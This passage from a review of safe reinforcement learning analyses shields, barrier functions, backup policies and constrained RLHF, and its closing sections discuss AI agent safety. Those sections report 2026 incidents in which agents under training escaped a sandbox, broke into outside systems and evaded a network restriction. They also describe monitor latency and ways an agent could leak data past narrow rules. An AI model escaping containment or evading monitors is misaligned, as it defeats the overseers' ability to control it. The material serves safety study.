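- On the larger bomb grid, both bridge tasks and a second media task, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian converged within a million steps.

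The looser limit makes rare violations a less plausible explanation for the failures, but tuning may still be partly responsible. Plain PPO learned quickly in the main experiments, and PPO-Lagrangian should behave more like plain PPO when the limit is loose. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that λ adjusted too slowly. The rival methods also came from a different software library, and the results average only three runs, compared with ten in the main experiments.

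The larger imbalance is that the shield was given the exact transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn where the lava was by entering it. The test shows that this information is valuable when it is available, but not that the shield uses it better than another method would. An older threshold shield with the same model would have been a useful comparison. The test comes from the paper that introduced the shield, and the results at 0.5 don't cover Pacman, the largest task.

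### ProSh: a risk budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, October 2025) removes this imbalance. It keeps the budget but replaces the known model with a neural network, the backup critic, which estimates the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action. The budget x limits expected cost instead of the probability of a violation.

At each step, ProSh does the following:

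1. The policy proposes two actions, the probability of each, and a budget for each.
2. The shield raises any budget that is lower than the critic's estimate for that action.
3. If the average budget t is still within x, the agent follows the proposal. Otherwise the shield mixes in a backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost b.

Ignoring discounting, the probability of the backup action is

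λ = (t − x) / (t − b)

If the agent has a budget of 5, the proposal needs 8 and the backup action needs 2, then λ = 3/6 = 0.5. The new average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which equals the budget.

After an action with budget y, ProSh carries any surplus over the critic's estimate to the next state. If y is 6 and the estimate is 4, the agent keeps a surplus of 2, whichever state comes next. The earlier shield let the agent assign the whole surplus to one outcome, but ProSh doesn't. In the two-room problem, ProSh would give each room a budget of 0.5, even if taking the risk were worth far more in the left room. This helps explain why the proof that ProSh can reach the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments.

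The safety guarantee depends on the critic. If its largest error for any state and action is Δ, the expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the initial budget. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the limit. The critic is likely to be least accurate at the start of training, so the bound offers little protection then. To improve it, ProSh lets the backup policy take over partway through some episodes, which provides data on low-cost behaviour. But a critic that has never seen a hazard may still underestimate its cost.

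### Six tasks against five baselines

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds. They compared it with CPO, FOCOPS, PPO-Sauté and two Lagrangian versions of TD3, one with a PID controller.

| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's cost during training | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté |
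| Hopper, speed limit | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, below PPO-Sauté |
| Point robot, circle | 10 | Within the limit after a brief early period | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Sauté |
| Car, circle | 10 | Within the limit after a brief early period | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Sauté |
| Point robot, goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not reliably | Below CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Sauté |
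| Car, goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, above it with the standard deviation added | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Sauté |

The researchers judged TD3-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS unsafe on all six tasks. The PID version matched ProSh on the half-cheetah but was unsafe on the other five. PPO-Sauté stayed safe on all six, though it earned very little reward on the two goal tasks.

This comparison is fairer because ProSh and the methods tested against it all started without a model and learned from the same kind of data. The results are decent evidence that a learned shield can reduce violations during training with a modest loss of reward. The brief early violations on the circle tasks are also to be expected from an untrained critic.

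The way the methods were compared somewhat favours ProSh. The rival methods used the settings that their software library supplies for each task. These may not suit limits of 5 and 10, because Liu and colleagues found that older methods can become erratic at tight limits. The criterion for "safe" also varies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues count the standard deviation when they call CPO and FOCOPS unsafe on the hopper task, but ProSh is unsafe by the same criterion on the car-goal task.

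PPO-Sauté's perfect record also warrants caution. In the CRAX benchmark, the method usually exceeded the budget, and its cost depended heavily on a single parameter. Settings can therefore matter more than the algorithm. The size of ProSh's advantage is also uncertain with three seeds, and ProSh's inventors again ran the comparison.

### Missing comparisons

None of these three papers tests a Lyapunov method, exploration with a Gaussian process or a rule learned by ILP. They don't show, for instance, whether a learned lava rule would prevent more violations than a Lyapunov method on the same grid. They also don't compare a model-based shield with a constrained optimiser that can use the same model.

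Tests that compare the families on the same tasks are hard to design. Krasowski and colleagues point out that even comparing methods with hard guarantees requires a shared definition of safe actions that all of them can use efficiently. ILP and Lyapunov methods have less in common, since ILP starts from labelled examples and Lyapunov methods start from a cost function and a safe baseline policy. A fair test would need to give both a similar amount of human help, for example by limiting the hours an engineer may spend on labels for ILP and on a baseline policy for the Lyapunov method.

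## Trials on physical robots

The quadrotors, grids and cars in these comparisons exist only in simulation, so the tests exclude any effects the programmers left out. A physical trial also tests those effects.

Delay is a common problem on physical robots. A controller that runs 60 times per second takes a step every 17 milliseconds. If the steering responds three steps late, a car moving at 3 metres per second travels another 15 centimetres before it starts to turn. Its next state then depends on earlier commands as well as on the current state and action, which breaks the basic assumption of an MDP. If sensor noise puts the estimated position off by 5 centimetres, that error uses up 5 centimetres of any safety margin. Wear also changes the dynamics, for example as tyres lose grip, but so slowly that little of it will show in a trial of a few hours.

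Researchers can imitate some of these effects in simulation. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, trained a simulated race car on equations that ignore the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it on equations that include them. Such tests are useful but cover only the differences that somebody thought to program.

Robot trials also differ in where the learning happens. Of the three below, the humanoid trial tests a finished policy trained in simulation, while the two race car trials test learning on the hardware, where every intermediate policy has to be safe too.

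### CBF-RL: a filter for training only

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a barrier function during training and remove it before deployment. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier h is the gap between robot and obstacle. If the policy proposes a velocity v, the simulated robot moves with

v_safe = v + max(0, (−αh − ∇h·v) / ‖∇h‖²) ∇h

where ∇h is the gradient of h and α sets how fast the robot may approach. This formula solves the filter's quadratic program directly, so it is cheap enough to run in 4,096 simulated environments at once. The agent also receives a penalty when the filter has to act:

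min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Suppose α is 1 per second, the gap is 0.5 metres and the policy proposes walking straight at the obstacle at 1 metre per second. The filter cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second. With σ = 0.5, the penalty is −0.5 for breaking the barrier condition and −0.63 for the size of the correction.

Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random maps.

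| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was switched off, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent trained without one, presumably because it had never experienced the results of its own bad proposals. Adding the penalty during training removed most of this problem. But even for the agent trained with both, switching off the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, so the claim that the policy can do without a filter at deployment needs some qualification.

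The filter also adds little to the penalty when the test has no disturbances. The rates were 92.7 and 91.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With random disturbances to the velocity, the rates were 91.7 and 87.6 per cent, and chance in the choice of maps is unlikely to explain that difference.

The theorem behind CBF-RL concerns a point that can change its velocity instantly. If the filter is on and each time step lasts Δt, then after k steps

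h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line within one step. The last term allows a small violation, which vanishes as the steps get shorter. Training used steps of 0.005 seconds, so the requirement for short steps is reasonable. The other assumptions don't fit the robot. A walking humanoid can't change its velocity instantly, and the deployed policy has no filter, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the trial.

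### The humanoid on the stairs

The robot was a Unitree G1 humanoid, whose policy sent target positions to 12 leg joints 50 times per second. On an obstacle course, it located obstacles with a depth camera and avoided them even when its velocity command pointed straight at one. It then climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre steps, using only its internal sensors to detect the steps. It also climbed rough and smooth concrete stairs outdoors.

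The only baseline in the robot trial was a policy trained without the barrier changes. On indoor stairs with 30-centimetre steps, the robot caught its foot and stumbled under the baseline policy, but climbed up and down under the CBF-RL policy. The barrier may not explain the whole difference, because the stair training also included a changed target for foot height and a penalty on foot force. The paper does not specify whether the baseline had these too.

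Yang and colleagues do not report how many robot runs or collisions there were, so the trial shows that the robot can do these things but not how often it fails.

They argue that noisy position estimates make a filter hard to use on a real robot. This is a fair concern, but the policy needs the same camera to find the obstacles, so it depends on those estimates even without the filter. A robot run with the filter on would have been the most useful comparison, but they report none.

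### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, learns on the robot itself. It starts with a cautious backup policy and decides at every step whether the new policy may act. For a proposed action a in state s at step t, it computes

Φ = cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a)

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and following the backup policy from then on. If Φ is below the budget d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. To make Q pessimistic, SOOPER adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of each step.

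Suppose the budget is 5, the run has accumulated a cost of 2 so far and the predicted future cost is 1, ignoring discounting. If the uncertainty adds 1.5, Φ is 4.5, which is within the budget, so the robot takes the new action. In a less familiar place, the uncertainty might add 2.5. Φ would then be 5.5, which is over the budget, so the backup policy would act instead.

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes are harmless. It earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which is the optimistic part of the method. A simulated run ends as soon as Φ reaches the budget, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the backup policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering the backup policy whenever it can safely earn more. In simulation, a version that did not end runs early kept incurring high costs.

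Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The proof requires a backup policy that is safe under every model that seems plausible at the outset, Gaussian noise, and known bounds on how complicated the dynamics are. It also sets the size of the uncertainty penalty:

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) β/σ

where n is the number of state variables, β the width of the model's error band, σ the standard deviation of the noise and C a bound that is at least the largest cost per step. With γ = 0.99, n = 7, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and C = 1, λ is about 7,200. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 per step would then use up a budget of 15 within three steps, and the backup policy would do nearly all the driving. In one set of simulations, Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ and found that lower ones gave higher rewards.

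### SOOPER on the race car

The robot was the same kind of remote-controlled race car that Vignola and colleagues used, with the same control rate and delays. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost again depended on the car's kinetic energy on contact, so a hard crash incurred a far higher cost than a light touch. Leaving the arena also incurred a cost.

Wendl and colleagues ran two experiments on the car, each with five seeds. In one, the backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's equations of motion. SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning. In the other, they trained the backup policy on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the backup policy while staying within the limit. The project page for *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also shows an unsafe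 baseline on the car.

The car satisfied the proof's assumptions only approximately. SOOPER used several neural networks instead of the set of plausible models analysed in the proof, and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Neither a simulator nor ten minutes of driving can establish that the backup policy is safe under every plausible model. Delays also don't fit the assumption of Gaussian noise. Simulations provide some reassurance about noise, since SOOPER stayed within budget on every task when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed actions that range from −1 to 1.

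### SBSRL: one policy for several possible cars

Vignola and colleagues call their own method Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL). The two teams share several members as well as the experimental set-up, so these trials are not fully independent evidence. SBSRL has no backup policy that can take over during a run. It checks each policy beforehand by simulating it on M sampled versions of the dynamics, f₁ to f_M, and requires

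J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ  for every m from 1 to M

After each episode, the algorithm adjusts any sampled version that conflicts with the new data. A separate constraint requires the policy to visit enough uncertain states to keep learning, and exploration stops when no safe policy can satisfy that constraint.

The safety proof works if at least one sampled version is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics. The policy is within the reduced budget on that version, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference. For n state variables, the number of samples has to be at least

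M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where B is the norm bound familiar from Gaussian-process exploration, and φ(ζ) is a positive number that grows as ζ shrinks. With n = 7 and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 98 samples if B is 1 and at least 3.6 million if B is 2, even with φ(ζ) set to zero.

The car used five models, which were neural networks instead of samples from a Gaussian process, and Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems do not apply to this version. To cope with the delays, the networks received five past measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. Neural networks replaced Gaussian processes because the latter become slow with so many inputs and so much data. In a cart-pole simulation, five networks were enough to keep the system safe throughout learning, and larger ensembles left a wider safety margin.

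The trial came closer to the theory in other respects. The theorem assumes separate episodes of limited length, and the car drove in such episodes. The theorem also requires prior knowledge, which Vignola and colleagues supplied by training the networks on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but suboptimal policy.

The car then learned for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The baseline started from the same networks but applied the cost limit only to the average of their predictions. SBSRL kept the cost within the limit, while the baseline had higher costs during training. Because the two versions differ only in how they treat model uncertainty, this is the best-controlled of the three robot trials, and its result agrees with the simulations. However, the cost limit of 15 deliberately allows minor contact with the tyres, so staying within it does not rule out collisions.

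### What zero violations can prove

Suppose every run has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest violation rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which this equals 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

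| Clean runs | Highest compatible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 225 | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SBSRL was run with three seeds of 75 episodes each. If all 225 episodes were independent and stayed within the limit, the bound would be 1.3 per cent. But Vignola and colleagues plot the average over the three seeds, which can hide a violation. Costs of 0, 0 and 40, for example, average 13.3, which is within the limit of 15. The episodes also aren't independent, because each policy learns from earlier episodes and all three seeds began with the same driving data, so a flaw in those data could affect every episode. If we count each seed as a single observation, the bound is 63 per cent. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two figures, but we can't determine where from the trial.

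By the same strict count, SOOPER's five seeds per experiment give a bound of 45 per cent. We can't calculate a bound for the humanoid without knowing the number of runs.

Even many training episodes can bound only the average violation rate during learning. The final policy could be safer or more dangerous than that average, so it needs its own test. At one minute per run, 3,000 runs without a violation take 50 hours, which is feasible for a small car. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take three million such runs, or almost six years of continuous driving, and wear would change the robot long before the test ended.

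Engineers can learn more from a few runs by choosing conditions that are likely to cause failures, as Yang and colleagues did when they commanded the humanoid to walk into an obstacle. If a robot passes 30 such tests, its failure rate in easier conditions is probably well below 10 per cent, although the calculation doesn't prove this. But 30 clean runs on dry stairs give no bound on the failure rate on wet stairs.

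## Language models: proofs, guidelines and incident reports

In reinforcement learning of a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. As long as the model only writes, engineers know the dynamics perfectly, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. But no formula defines which texts are harmful. Once the model can use tools, for example to run a command or fetch a web page, the next state also depends on outside software and people. Nobody has modelled these, whereas engineers can at least approximate the physics of a robot on stairs.

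Constrained optimisation carries over to language models most easily because it needs only a measured cost. Shields and invariants depend on a dynamics model, so they carry over only partly.

### A harm budget for text

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to increase the predicted reward. If one reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful answer can score well even if it is harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by adding a cost model for harm, which turned the task into a constrained MDP.

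To train the cost model, people pick the more harmful of two answers and also label each one safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss for one pair as

−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂c(y₂))

where y₁ is the more harmful answer, s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the two costs are 1.5 and −0.5, the cost model gives an 88 per cent probability that the first answer is the more harmful and an 82 per cent probability that it is unsafe. The language model π then has to

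maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

for prompts x and answers y. The KL term keeps π close to the model it started from, π_ref. Training alternates between PPO updates of the language model and updates of the multiplier λ, so this is essentially PPO-Lagrangian applied to text.

The budget is weaker here than in the robot benchmarks because safe answers have negative costs. With d = 0, eight harmless answers with a cost of −1 each offset one answer with a cost of 8.

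Safe RLHF also needs three trained models, for reward, cost and language, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes the memory and computing time this takes. That paper's method and SafeDPO both build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the multiplier and extends the method to models that also take images.

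Other successors change the constraint or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two that change the constraint. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, trades off reward against cost while the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

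### Keeping every trial policy within the limit

A changing multiplier lets the policy exceed its budget during training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim instead for every policy that produces an answer during training to satisfy the constraints, including policies that the algorithm tries only to collect feedback.

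Their method, ZO-LBPG, uses harmlessness scores that have to stay above a threshold, so the signs are the reverse of those for costs. If V_r is the expected helpfulness and αᵢ is the margin by which the policy meets constraint i, the method maximises the barrier objective

B = V_r + η Σ log αᵢ

and its gradient is

∇B = ∇V_r + η Σ ∇αᵢ / αᵢ

With η = 0.05, a constraint's gradient has a weight of 0.1 when the constraint's margin is 0.5, and 5 when the margin is 0.01. Unlike λ, this weight rises before the constraint is violated.

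The algorithm never observes the scores. It moves the policy's parameters a short distance μ in a random direction v, generates one answer before the move and one after it, and asks several evaluators to compare them. If a share p of evaluators prefer the second answer, the standard model of such choices implies a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)), so 73 per cent implies a difference of about 1. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm multiplies each difference by its v, averages the products and multiplies the result by d/μ, where d is now the number of trainable parameters. Evaluators also judge single answers as harmless or not, which gives the margins. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use only values, not derivatives.

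To limit each update, the algorithm subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated margin, which gives α_low, and adds one to the estimated rate at which the margin changes, which gives β_high. The update may then have a length of at most

α_low / (√(M α_low) + 2β_high)

where M bounds the curvature. For example, with α_low = 0.2, β_high = 0.4 and M = 1, the limit is 0.16. In the worst case, the margin then falls by 0.4 × 0.16 + ½ × 0.16² ≈ 0.077, which is less than half of 0.2. The formula ensures this for any values, so one update can't cross the boundary. A second limit keeps the step short enough for B to increase.

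The main theorem states that over T updates, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy keeps all its margins at or above cη, and every trial policy keeps them at or above cη/2. The constant c depends on the problem. The proof assumes:

- a known starting policy that meets every constraint with some margin;
- evaluators whose choices follow a known formula;
- expected scores that change smoothly with the policy's parameters;
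- a direction, wherever some margins are small, that increases all of them at once.

As with SBSRL, the guarantee covers only expected values, so individual answers can still be harmful.

### Eight parameters and 157 million judgements

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a method that adjusts multipliers. One test used a random MDP with six states, three actions and three constraints. The other used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, but trained only an add-on with eight parameters. Reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project simulated the human judges.

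| Test | Measure | ZO-LBPG | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDP, low noise | Policies that broke a constraint | 0% | 66.6% |
| | Shortfall from the best reward | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Random MDP, high noise | Policies that broke a constraint | 0% | 68.9% |
| | Shortfall from the best reward | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Language model | Policies that broke the constraint | 0% | 43.5% |
| | Final helpfulness | 2.74 | 2.94 |

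ZO-LBPG improved helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 with no measured violations in three runs. This is decent evidence that the barrier works better than a multiplier during training, but the comparison is a little unfair. The multiplier method targets a margin of exactly zero, so it is bound to cross zero often. The same method with a stricter threshold would have been a better baseline.

The theorem gives no guarantee for these runs or for the language-model test, because its lower bound on the probability is below zero in both cases. For these runs, δ = 0.05 and there are 2,000 updates, so Tδ is 100. Chen and colleagues also replaced the theoretical error allowances with much smaller ones based on the observed spread. The language-model test used 1,024 answers per update to estimate the margin, but the paper's formulas would require on the order of 10¹⁷ even with the most favourable c. The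 smallest margin in that test was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the true margin may have been negative at that point.

Scaling to more parameters looks very hard. Each language-model run used about 157 million simulated judgements to train eight parameters. One term in the theoretical number of judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies that term by 32.

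### Two incidents as case reports

The model in that test had no tools, and its answers were limited to 128 tokens. Two incidents in 2026 involved agents with tools. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and reached the live internet.

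OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, in response to the July incident and signs of rapidly growing capability. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After the September incident it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later disclosures.

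These two cases don't give a failure rate, but they provide some evidence about monitoring. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is a weak test because OpenAI expanded the system with that incident in mind. The September breach was a new case, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later.

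Even so, the monitor acted after the violation, whereas a shield is supposed to act before it. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take more than 200 in those 18 minutes. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or an automated system must first give the order. Monitoring also adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

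### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

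The guidelines cover three technical layers:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Developers check the training tasks for loopholes, penalise attempts to exploit them, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- Containment should keep the agent inside its environment. Developers harden the sandbox and the systems around it, attack them with their own models to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.
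- Monitoring should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist Bu Shuqing, also describes the review process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to investigate the cause and publish its findings. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

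The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that all of it together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that relying on a list of risks can miss the ones nobody thought of. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if something prevented it. That seems sensible, because near misses are usually more common than accidents, so counting them gives a better measure of how often safeguards are tested.

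OpenAI later proposed shared industry standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

### What a shield would need

| Requirement | Shield on the icy grid | OpenAI's training guidelines |
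|---|---|---|
| Specification | A formula: never enter the lava | Descriptions of misaligned behaviour, with alert thresholds |
| Model | Every possible result of every move | No complete model; attacks on the sandbox search for gaps |
| Proof | Computed from the first two | A written argument that people review and can veto |

A pessimist could argue that formal methods have little to offer language models, because no one can list everything that may happen when an agent runs a program it has just written. The specification is also hard to write, since there is no agreed way to translate a requirement like "do not deceive the user" into logic.

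*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how much an argument without such a model has to assume. Its argument rests on four claims: training has come close to an equilibrium of a debate game, the system then makes few mistakes, the error rate stays low during deployment, and errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. The last claim is plausible for a system that gives research advice, because people can check and average many answers, but it is much harder to defend for an agent with access to real systems, where one bad action may cause such an outcome.

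On the other reading, developers can enforce narrow rules on tool use now, because some violations are visible in the action itself. An example is

G(request(h) → allowed(h))

which means that the agent may contact a host h only if h is on an approved list. A program can check each request before it goes out, without predicting how the host will respond. A rule with a memory, such as "after reading a password, send nothing outside", needs a monitor with only two states and would catch the two-step leak that AutoSpec's rules could miss.

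The closest real example is OpenAI's commitment, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), to train frontier models with no live internet access. The rule is simple and needs no judgement about the agent's intentions, but the September agent got out through a gap in a restriction with the same purpose. A proof about request(h) covers only the requests that pass through the checker, so engineers still need a correct model of every route out of the sandbox. That model is far smaller than one of the whole internet, but the September escape shows that even a leading developer can get it wrong.

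A narrow rule also doesn't restrict what the agent does within it. An agent allowed to write to a shared folder could put a password there, and another program could then send it out. The rule against internet access is practical in training partly because OpenAI can train models without live access. In internal deployment, employees can give the models access to more of the internet, company messages and code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and monitoring.
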